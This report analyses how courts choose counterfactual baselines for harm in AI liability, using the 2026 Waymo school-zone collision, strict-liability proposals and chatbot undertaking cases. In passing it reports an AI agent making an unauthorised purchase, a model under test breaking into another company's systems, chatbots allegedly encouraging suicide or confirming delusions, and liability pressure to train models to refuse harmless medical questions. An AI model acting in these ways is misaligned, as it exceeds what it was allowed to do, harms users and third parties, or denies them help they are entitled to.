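# The counterfactual baseline for harm in AI liability law

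## What a counterfactual baseline is and where liability law uses one

A counterfactual baseline is the alternative course of events that people compare with what actually happened to decide whether an act harmed someone, and by how much. In liability law, courts make such comparisons at several points when deciding who must pay for an injury, and they often use different baselines at different points. The choice of baseline is unusually open when an injury involves an AI system. For example, one can compare a self-driving car with an ordinary driver, a very good driver, a better-designed car or an empty road, and these comparisons may give different answers about the same accident.

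For example, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for the intersection in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require medical transport.

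Five days later, Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. By this comparison, the girl was better off with a computer driving, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, and at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it would be at 14 mph.

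### One collision, several comparisons

Another possible baseline is the same street without the Waymo. The girl would have crossed and gone to school unhurt, so by this comparison the car made her worse off. This is the natural comparison for anyone who wants the cars off the road. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported calls for the company's suspension, though some local advocates sided with Waymo.

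Waymo's comparison instead keeps everything the same up to the moment the girl appeared (the same car, the same spot, the same 17 mph) and changes only who reacts. One could equally compare the robotaxi with a more typical human driver, which would make it look even better. Billy Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit while many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have done much more damage.

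On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator with the power to order recalls, opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's driving system. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. It would also examine how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. Most of these questions concern the period before the girl stepped out, which Waymo's comparison holds fixed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous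 vehicles, raised a similar concern in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argued that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent human would have responded to the risks of the setting.

How fast should the car have been going? The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. Damien Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, concluded that the car was probably exceeding the 15-mph limit moments earlier. If it had held a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15-mph zone, over the limit, about 1.6 seconds before the crash. But the car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, and the NTSB doesn't give its speed in the 15-mph zone.

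Two miles an hour sounds like a quibble, but some rough arithmetic suggests that it matters. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs in order to slow from speed *v₁* to speed *v₂* is

*d* = (*v₁*² − *v₂*²) / 2*a*

where *a* is the rate of deceleration. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², which is 253. Stopping completely from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², which is 225. So a car that approached at 15 mph, and braked just as hard over the same few yards, would have stopped short of the girl. The margin is thin, and the inputs are Waymo's rounded figures, so nobody should treat this as a reconstruction. It also leaves out something in the slower car's favour. The girl came from the Waymo's left and met its right-hand corner, which means that she had almost cleared its path, and a car arriving a little later would have given her more time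 to do so.

The facts of the crash stay the same, but the robotaxi's effect on the girl depends on the baseline. It injured her if the comparison is with no car, spared her a worse injury if the comparison is with an attentive human driving at 17 mph, and hit her unnecessarily if the comparison is with a car going 15 mph.

Even "without the system" can mean more than one thing. If there had been no robotaxi to hire, the passenger who wanted a ride to the school that morning might have cancelled the trip, and there would have been no car. Or a person might have driven the passenger there and left by the same street. That driver would have been near the girl, but not necessarily at the same spot in the same second. A car at 17 mph covers 25 feet in a second, so a slightly longer wait at the stop sign could have been enough for the two to miss each other. Waymo's comparison with an attentive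 human driver therefore tests the car's reactions, but it is a poor forecast of what would have happened that morning if Waymo did not exist.

The official inquiries remain open as far as the public record shows. NHTSA followed its opening notice with a long list of questions about how Waymo maps school zones and determines the speed limit in each, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what relevant design changes it had made over the previous three years. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but leaves the answers blank. On 9 November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over cars that pass stopped school buses. It mentioned the January probe but reported no outcome. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause.

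### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law, rather than either agency, determines whether Waymo owes the girl any money. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can order one party to compensate another. The most common tort is negligence. The person who sues for it (the claimant, or in American courts the plaintiff) must establish a duty, a breach, causation and damage, normally by showing that each is more likely than not.

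A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure certain people. Drivers owe one to everybody on or near the road, so the duty is seldom disputed in traffic cases. A company whose software reaches strangers through several other firms can more easily dispute that it owes them one. Breach is the failure to take reasonable care that makes a defendant negligent. Causation links the breach to the injury. Damage is the injury or loss, and damages are the money a court awards for it.

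Strict liability requires no breach of duty, so a defendant can be liable for harm they caused without proof that they were careless. Courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its keeper cannot avoid liability by showing that the cage was good.

Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, falls somewhere between the two. Lawyers often call it strict because the claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. But she must prove that the product was defective, which requires a standard of comparison. If one item was made incorrectly, the court can compare it with the maker's own specification. If the complaint is about the design, every unit matches the specification, so the court needs another standard, such as a safer design that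 the maker could have used or the safety that people were entitled to expect. Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the taxis, so a claimant could try to show careless operation, a defective design, or both.

The starting point for causation is the but-for test, under which conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The textbook example is the 1968 English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. Three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died some hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent, but Barnett's widow lost because the evidence was that, even with proper care, the hospital could not have identified the poison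 and given an antidote in time to save him.

Passing the but-for test is usually necessary for liability, but not enough. Every injury has countless but-for causes, including the claimant's decision to get up that morning. Courts therefore also ask whether the injury is the kind of result that made the conduct wrongful. American lawyers call this proximate cause, or the scope of liability. In *Berry v Sugar Notch Borough*, a Pennsylvania case of 1899, a tree blew down onto a moving tram and injured the motorman, who sued the town. The town replied that he had been speeding. At a lawful speed the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, but the court rejected the defence because speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. The Santa Monica crash could raise the same issue. An argument that the Waymo's speed merely brought it level with the girl at the wrong instant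 would describe the same kind of coincidence as in *Berry*. The argument that its speed left too little room to stop is much stronger, since stopping distance is one of the reasons for speed limits near schools.

### Where a baseline enters

If the girl sued, a court would have to make a comparison at four points, and it would not use the same alternative at each.

A court would need to know whether the girl hit by the Waymo robotaxi suffered any harm, because negligence without damage gives no right to compensation, however bad the driving was. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* carried the police account, in which first responders examined her and reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor ones. If she had a bruise, the baseline is her condition without it, which takes little imagination to establish because she was in that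 condition a minute earlier.

Before-and-after comparisons fail when a person's condition was already changing. If an AI diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the patient may be worse off a year later than on the day of the scan, but the tumour would have caused some of that decline even if the tool had detected it. Or she may be better off because another treatment helped a little, and still have lost the full recovery that a correct reading would have given her. In both cases, the court has to compare her actual condition with the unobserved condition she would have been in if the tool had detected the tumour.

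To decide breach, the court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done, given what that person could have known at the time. What would then have happened to the girl is a separate question. Waymo's 14-mph figure is relevant to breach because, if the model is sound, it is evidence that the car reacted at least as well as a careful human would have. It is little evidence of whether the car approached at a careful speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman observed that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones and much worse safety records. Careful drivers are safer partly because they choose speeds at which they will not need quick reflexes. If the claim is for a defective product, the court compares designs or expectations at this stage.

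Once a court has found a breach, it must decide whether the breach caused the injury. To do this, it imagines the same events without the fault. In a driving case, it keeps the car on the street and removes only the careless driving. It does so because the law requires that the careless part of the conduct, and not merely the conduct as a whole, caused the injury, which this report calls tortious-aspect causation. The judge in *Barnett* reasoned this way when he imagined the same hospital and the same poison, but with a doctor who examined the patient.

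The outcome therefore depends heavily on which fault the claimant alleges. If the court finds that a careful driver would have been doing 15 mph, the fault is the extra 2 mph. Without it, on the arithmetic above, the car would have stopped in time, so the fault caused the injury. If the only fault lay in what the car did after the collision, which NHTSA also chose to examine, correcting it would not have prevented the collision. The claim for the bruise would then fail, even though the company was careless and its car hit the girl. Under strict liability for an activity, the claimant doesn't need to show fault, and the court compares what happened with a world in which the activity did not take place. That test is far easier for a claimant to meet.

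Finally, courts use a counterfactual baseline to set the amount of damages. Lord Blackburn gave the classic formula in a British case of 1880, defining damages as the sum that will put the injured party in the position he would have been in if he had not suffered the wrong. This is simple to apply to a bruise, but for a child with a permanent injury, the court has to estimate the decades of earnings and medical costs she would have had without it. If careful driving would have made a collision gentler but not prevented it, the defendant in principle owes only for the additional harm, provided that the court can determine how much there was.

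The girl's own conduct might also count, because California courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. The police said that she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. To judge a child's conduct, the courts make another hypothetical comparison, with what a reasonably careful child of the same age would have done.

### Harm as a comparison

Much of this rests on an idea that philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An event harms a person if she would otherwise have been better off. If *W* stands for how well her life goes, the size of the harm is

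*H* = *W*(without the event) − *W*(with the event)

and a negative *H* means that the event benefited her. The attraction of the account is that it deals easily with cases like the missed tumour, where a before-and-after comparison goes astray. It also gives harm a size, which anyone who has to calculate compensation needs, and it is the starting point for several of the formal definitions that computer scientists have proposed for AI agents.

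The formula leaves its first term open. "Without the event" can mean without the car, without the software or without the extra 2 mph, and the choice determines whether *H* is positive or negative. A sensible reply is that the right alternative is whatever would in fact have happened, but for the Santa Monica street that brings back the uncertainty about the passenger's other plans. Two difficulties remain even when everybody knows exactly what would have happened.

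One problem concerns backup causes. A driver knocks down a pedestrian, and a second car close behind would have knocked him down just as hard a moment later. Without the first driver, the pedestrian would have been no better off, so *H* is zero, and on this account the first driver did not harm him. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. The but-for test has the same problem because it relies on the same comparison, and courts have had to make exceptions to it.

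Waymo's 14-mph figure comes from a model of an attentive human driver in the robotaxi's place. The figure can help to answer a charge of careless driving, but it gives no reason to think that a backup cause would have hurt the girl if the robotaxi had not hit her. No report of the crash describes a second car about to hit her.

The other difficulty concerns omissions. A woman buys a concert ticket for a friend, then changes her mind and uses it herself. The friend would have been better off with the ticket, so by the formula she harmed him, although he lost nothing that was ever his. Tort law mostly avoids this result because there is generally no duty to confer benefits on other people, so failing to confer one is not a breach. A company might likewise have a self-driving system that is safer than human drivers but keep it off the road for another year of testing. Some people will be hurt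 that year in crashes the system would have prevented. On the counterfactual comparative account, the delay harmed each of them, but they would have no claim in almost any court.

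## Comparing with a world without the system

A company that releases a self-driving system may have to pay the people the system injures. On the simplest view, the company should pay for every injury that would not have happened if it had never released the system. The baseline is the same world without the system, so it doesn't matter how thoroughly the company tested it or whether anyone could have done better.

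Sometimes this comparison is easy. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental AI agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a newspaper reporter's money on eggs without his permission. (An AI agent carries out tasks rather than just answering questions.) *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) points out that OpenAI had already built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, a court would need to know how good those safeguards were. Under the no-system baseline, it would only need to establish that without Operator the reporter would have kept his $31.43 and not received the eggs.

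### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued in detail for using this baseline, though only for the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes the main problem as a negative externality, meaning harm that an activity causes to outsiders. A developer collects the revenue from a powerful model, but if terrorists use the model to build a bioweapon, most of the people killed will have no connection to the developer. If the developer had to pay for such harm, it would weigh the risk like any other business cost.

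Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law leaves out much of the risk of releasing an AI system. He imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the danger to others on the road. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, by looking for a missing precaution without questioning the decision to release the system. If someone got round a model's safeguards and used it to run a huge scam, a developer that had done all the standard safety work would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

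Nobody yet knows how to build an advanced AI system that reliably does what its makers intend, so a developer can take every precaution that experts recommend and still release something dangerous. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil attributes some failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Someone injured by such a failure cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer neglected. If courts consider only precautions when they judge negligence, she loses her case, even though she would not have been hurt if the developer had never released the model.

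Keeping tigers and blasting rock carry strict liability because they are dangerous even when done carefully. American lawyers call such activities abnormally dangerous, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the creation of frontier AI as one of them. As in negligence, the defendant would pay only for foreseeable harms of the kind that make the activity dangerous. A blaster pays if flying rock hits a passer-by, but not if the passer-by trips over the blaster's lunchbox. Weil's proposal is therefore narrower than the simplest view, under which the developer would pay for any harm that would not have happened without the system.

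Weil sees two practical advantages in strict liability. It rewards a developer for any measure that prevents injuries, including measures nobody has invented yet, whereas under negligence a developer that already meets the expected standard gains little in court by going further. Strict liability also spares judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

Porcaro (2026) made the second point in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro admitted that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data. Henson (2024) made a similar proposal in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, based on developers'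 admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

Liability deters developers only up to the amount they can pay. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a company anyway, making it ten times worse costs the company nothing more. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should charge for that risk through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages. Without the system, each would have been only $100,000 better off. The other $20 million is for the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, and a jury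 would have to estimate its probability. Weil calls that a formidable challenge, but argues that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information.

Strict liability for AI is still mostly a proposal. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

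*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise modelled on nuclear power liability, in which only the developer is strictly liable, up to a cap. One reason for the cap is that extremely large liabilities would probably make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. Weil thinks scaling back may be the right response when an activity is dangerous, and that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

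### The truck driver's longer route

Economists distinguish the care level, which is how carefully someone does an activity, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do or whether they do it at all. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School and disagrees with Weil, explains the difference with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is a bit prettier. He drives perfectly, but every extra mile adds to the risk that he kills a pedestrian. Few judges, if any, would let a jury hold him liable on the ground that the scenery was not worth the danger.

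Suppose a driver values the scenery on a longer route at $2, and the extra miles cause, on average, $5 of injury to other people. Under negligence, he pays none of the $5 if he drives carefully, so he takes the longer route. Under strict liability, he expects to pay all of it, so he takes the shorter route.

Weil thinks releasing a frontier model is like choosing the longer route. Ramakrishnan replies that one can just as well describe a risky release as a careless way of developing AI, and that courts can find an activity negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot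 play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts would treat AI developers as leniently as they treat drivers. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, including some that are hard to justify, but has no similar custom of accepting AI systems whose dangers their makers cannot predict. Juries receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of activity levels. A developer that told them it had released a model despite being unable to control it would risk punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged encouragement, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

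*Lance* is good evidence that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a product. *Bolton* is weaker support because Miss Stone lost her case. Balls had so rarely been hit out of the cricket ground that the club was entitled to keep playing. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an entire activity was negligent, partly because they prefer to leave such questions to legislatures.

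If a jury did find that the release was careless, much of the practical difference between the two theories would disappear. Negligence would then compare the harm with a world without the system, which is the comparison strict liability uses from the start. The theories differ mainly over releases that a court considers justified. For example, a model might do far more good than harm but still injure a few people, even though its developer took every sensible precaution. Strict liability would require the developer to compensate those people, while negligence would leave them to bear their own losses.

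### How far the baseline reaches

The no-system baseline covers many injuries, because a general-purpose AI model can be a but-for cause of almost anything its users do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that is exceptionally good at teaching people to code. A beginner learns enough from it to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. He could not have done this without the model, so on the simplest view the developer owes the victim the money. Few people would hold a human teacher liable for giving the same lessons in good faith.

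In another of his examples, a developer supplies a model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. A patient receives a wrong diagnosis. The university may well deserve to pay, but the simplest view also makes the developer liable, even if it had no reason to distrust the university. Ramakrishnan points out that this problem is worse for foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many uses, than for a system that only drives cars, because the developer has far more possible misuses to foresee and insure against.

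Weil can accept these examples, since an ordinary coding lesson is not abnormally dangerous. But he still has to say which capabilities are, and that is difficult. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is a good candidate, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, should count. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the danger each ability creates against the reasons for releasing it, which is what a negligence court would do anyway. The model bill partly avoids this problem by making liability depend on the amount of harm. But it still has to define a frontier model, and it does so partly by whether the model can cause harm on that scale.

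Courts would face further obstacles if they tried to adopt Weil's rule without legislation. They have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gun manufacturer, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. The most recent American restatement of the law also excludes activities in common use. As more companies develop models with dangerous abilities, courts will find it harder to call such models uncommon.

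### Benefits that other people keep

Even within its proper limits, strict liability may stop developers from doing worthwhile work, because some of the benefits are externalised, meaning that others gain but the developer is not paid for it. If a chatbot helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, the patient may gain decades of life, while the developer receives a share of a monthly subscription.

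Let *B* be the developer's own gain from a release, *E* the externalised benefit, and *L* the expected cost of the injuries that remain after reasonable precautions. The release does more good than harm if

*B* + *E* > *L*

but a strictly liable developer will go ahead only if *B* > *L*. When *L* is greater than *B* but less than *B* + *E*, strict liability prevents a release that would have been worthwhile. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would have to bear all the costs of a useful activity even though they receive only some of its benefits.

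An old reply to this comes from *Powell v Fall*, an English case of 1880 in which sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge reasoned that if a machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". On this reasoning, the owner of the haystack should not have to subsidise the engine. Weil similarly argues that if faster AI development is worth the risk, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace.

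Ramakrishnan replies that developers choose which markets to enter, as well as whether to stay in the market at all. Suppose a company could earn the same profit, before any liability, from a chatbot for the public or from software for businesses. Some members of the public are mentally ill, and conversations with them carry a greater risk of tragedy. Strict liability would push the company towards business customers, even if the public chatbot would do more good. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence liability also has this effect to some extent, but expects it to be smaller.

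The same pressure affects individual answers. If someone asks what dose of a common medicine is safe, a good answer will usually help, but occasionally the person will use it to hurt themselves. A subscriber pays the same fee whether the model answers or refuses, so the developer earns almost nothing extra from answering and could face an enormous claim. Training the model to refuse is therefore safer for the developer.

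Weil would subsidise externalised benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. He doesn't think a useful industry should receive hidden public support by being left free to injure people. This is fair in principle, but a general grant would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse the question about medicine. To change that, the government would have to pay specifically for the helpful answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could run such a detailed scheme.

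Other industries offer suggestive evidence about the effects of limiting liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists several technologies that developed under limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. These are selected successes, so they do not show how much the protection helped. Childhood vaccines are a closer comparison. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting legal protection with reviving American vaccine production. But Congress combined that protection with a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault, so the law can protect a useful product without leaving the people it injures uncompensated.

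The objection is weaker against liability for catastrophes alone, since few helpful answers carry a serious risk of killing 100 people at once. However, the model bill would add up deaths from separate incidents over twelve months without subtracting lives saved. A frontier model that gave medical advice to hundreds of millions of people could pass the threshold through scattered mistakes, even if it had prevented many more deaths than it caused.

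### When careless help is better than none

Negligence law sometimes uses the no-system baseline too, but there it tends to favour the defendant. People generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but if they choose to help, they may have a duty to do it carefully. American lawyers call this the law of voluntary undertakings.

The standard rule comes from section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. As a Kansas court stated it in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, the rule covers anyone who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. If they fail to take reasonable care, they are liable for physical harm when the failure "increases the risk of such harm" or when the other person suffers the harm because they relied on the service.

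A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Tavarez v. Lelakis*, a 1998 New York case. Tavarez, a housekeeper, was cleaning above kitchen cabinets while Lelakis, the apartment's owner, steadied her stepladder. When the telephone rang, Lelakis excused herself and went to answer it. Tavarez kept working, and within a minute she fell and fractured a vertebra. The court asked whether Lelakis had left Tavarez more vulnerable than if Lelakis had never helped. It found no evidence of this, because the ladder was no shakier than an ordinary one, Tavarez had not climbed it in reliance on Lelakis, and she could have stepped down when Lelakis left.

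Cases are harder when poor help is still better than none. Suppose a person in crisis has a 10% chance of serious self-harm tonight if nobody helps. A careful helper would reduce it to 4%, but a careless one reduces it only to 7%. The careless helper has lowered the risk compared with no help, but left it higher than careful help would have. In *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, Waisman (2024) found that courts disagree about whether such a helper should be liable, and that the Restatements leave the question open. He argues that courts should normally compare with no help, because tort law generally holds people liable for adding to danger. He makes an exception for a rescuer who takes charge of someone in an emergency and then acts in bad faith.

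On his approach, a chatbot company would usually not be liable just because its system comforted a distressed user but failed to suggest a crisis line. This has some merit, because if companies had to pay whenever their chatbots' help fell short of a good counsellor's, they might train them to end such conversations at the first sign of trouble. But a chatbot that encourages suicide, or confirms a delusion that leads to it, may push the risk above 10%. A claimant could then satisfy either comparison, and could also argue that the company had created a new danger, without relying on the law of undertakings.

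Someone who relies on a chatbot might have found help elsewhere without it. A lonely teenager who spends every evening talking to one might otherwise have confided in a parent, a friend or a doctor. If so, the company cannot use as its baseline the 10% risk for someone with nobody to talk to. The claimant would need evidence that the chatbot had displaced other help, such as messages showing that the user cancelled an appointment or decided not to talk to a relative.

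A company might also deny that it ever undertook to protect anyone. That would be easier to deny about a general-purpose assistant than about a product sold as emotional support. But a developer that cites its mental-health safeguards as proof of care may give the claimant evidence that it did undertake to protect users.

Ending the conversation also carries risk. The court in *Tavarez* said that helpers can generally stop when they like, but if their help has left the other person worse off and a reasonable person would continue, they must withdraw with reasonable care. Lelakis, who was helping Tavarez on a ladder, said that she was leaving, and Tavarez could climb down. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot may have no similarly safe way to stop, so suddenly refusing to talk could be careless even if the company had no duty to start the conversation.

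The person hurt may not be the user. In one lawsuit that Ramakrishnan describes, a chatbot allegedly confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and he killed her. California has a related rule for third parties. The claimant must show that the defendant undertook a service that it should have recognised as necessary for the third person's protection, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. This is hard to show for someone who never used the chatbot. A claim that the chatbot made the man more dangerous avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on any promise to help.

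## Comparing with what a careful human would have done

A court can compare an AI system with a careful person doing the same task, rather than with a world without the system. The company responsible for the system pays for an injury if the careful person would have avoided it, and owes nothing otherwise. The court judges each event separately, so the company is liable for such an injury even if its system has a good record elsewhere.

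Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) explains the idea with cranes. A crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by. He was careless, so he is liable in negligence, and his employer may be too. If the operator does everything right but the crane tips over, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product. If a computer operates the crane and mistakes the drop-off point, the law treats the accident like the crane tipping over, because the computer is a product. Abbott thinks it is more like the operator's mistake, since the computer has taken over his job and failed at it in the same way.

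### The reasonable driver

Lawyers call the careful human in this comparison the reasonable person, who is more careful than the average person. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. The law also makes little allowance for a defendant's own limits. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard, and it burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he was not very intelligent and had done his best, but the court still held him to the standard of ordinary prudence.

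William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman want legislatures to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful human driver. *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) proposes a new legal category, the "computer driver", which would let an injured person sue the manufacturer for the software's negligent driving. Under the statute they drafted for *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), a computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances.

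In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen describe a car owner asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for napping. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the owner. If he had been driving, the pedestrian's family would have had a simple claim against him, because American courts generally treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence. Under the proposal, the family could make the same simple claim against the manufacturer, without having to find the fault in the code or design a better car.

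The main attraction of this standard is that it is familiar. Courts have judged human drivers for over a century, and jurors know the basic traffic rules. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, also considers it simpler to judge what a system did than how its makers designed it. Under this standard, someone hit by a car that software was driving would not have a harder claim than if a person had been driving. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability too, but Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, argues that it should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. A product liability claim may require a software expert, and few people would hire one to recover the cost of a bumper.

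Careful driving includes allowing for other people's mistakes. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, based on a real crash, a robotaxi starts to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming driver is speeding, but he is in a turn-only lane, so the software expects him to slow down and turn. He goes straight instead, and the robotaxi makes an emergency stop directly in front of him. The company blames the other driver, but a careful human would probably have waited for him to pass. Under the usual rules for sharing fault, both sides could have to pay.

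Dividing fault is harder when a person and a computer take turns driving a car. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman warn that manufacturers could use the complexity of these handovers to escape claims that would succeed against a human driver. Their draft statute therefore gives someone who takes over from the computer a short period in which a court cannot hold them partly to blame.

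Abbott reaches a similar standard for a nearly opposite reason, because he thinks the law is too strict about machines. Courts judge a human driver's mistakes under negligence law but treat a computer's mistakes as product defects, for which the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. A business therefore has a reason to prefer a human to a computer, even when the computer is safer.

Abbott imagines a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion miles. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer would save nine of them, but replacing the human with another copy of the original computer would save 90. He would therefore accept a weaker incentive to improve the software if more people adopted it as a result.

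Under his proposal, a manufacturer would qualify for the negligence standard only by proving that its system is safer on average than a person. If the manufacturer predicted one death per 200 million miles and claimants showed that the real figure was one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again. Even a system that qualified could be negligent in a particular case. For example, diagnostic software might outperform doctors overall but be poor at detecting lung cancer. If it missed a tumour that a doctor should have seen, its maker would probably be liable.

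Abbott somewhat overstates how strict the present law is. Proving a design defect can be harder than proving that a car ran a red light, so negligence may be the easier claim for some claimants. The people who would lose from Abbott's change are those whom a careful human would also have hit, but who could show that a better design would have spared them. Widen and Koopman protect these people by keeping both negligence and design-defect claims.

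### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain compares self-driving vehicles with a careful human driver when deciding which ones to allow on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, using a statement of safety principles. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

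These aims use different baselines. A robotaxi could drive as safely as a careful human, mile for mile, and still make the roads more dangerous if people used it for journeys they would otherwise have made by train. Comparing it with a careful driver would miss the extra traffic, which a comparison with roads without robotaxis would include.

The phrase comes from the law on human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. In Britain, driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is the offence of careless driving.

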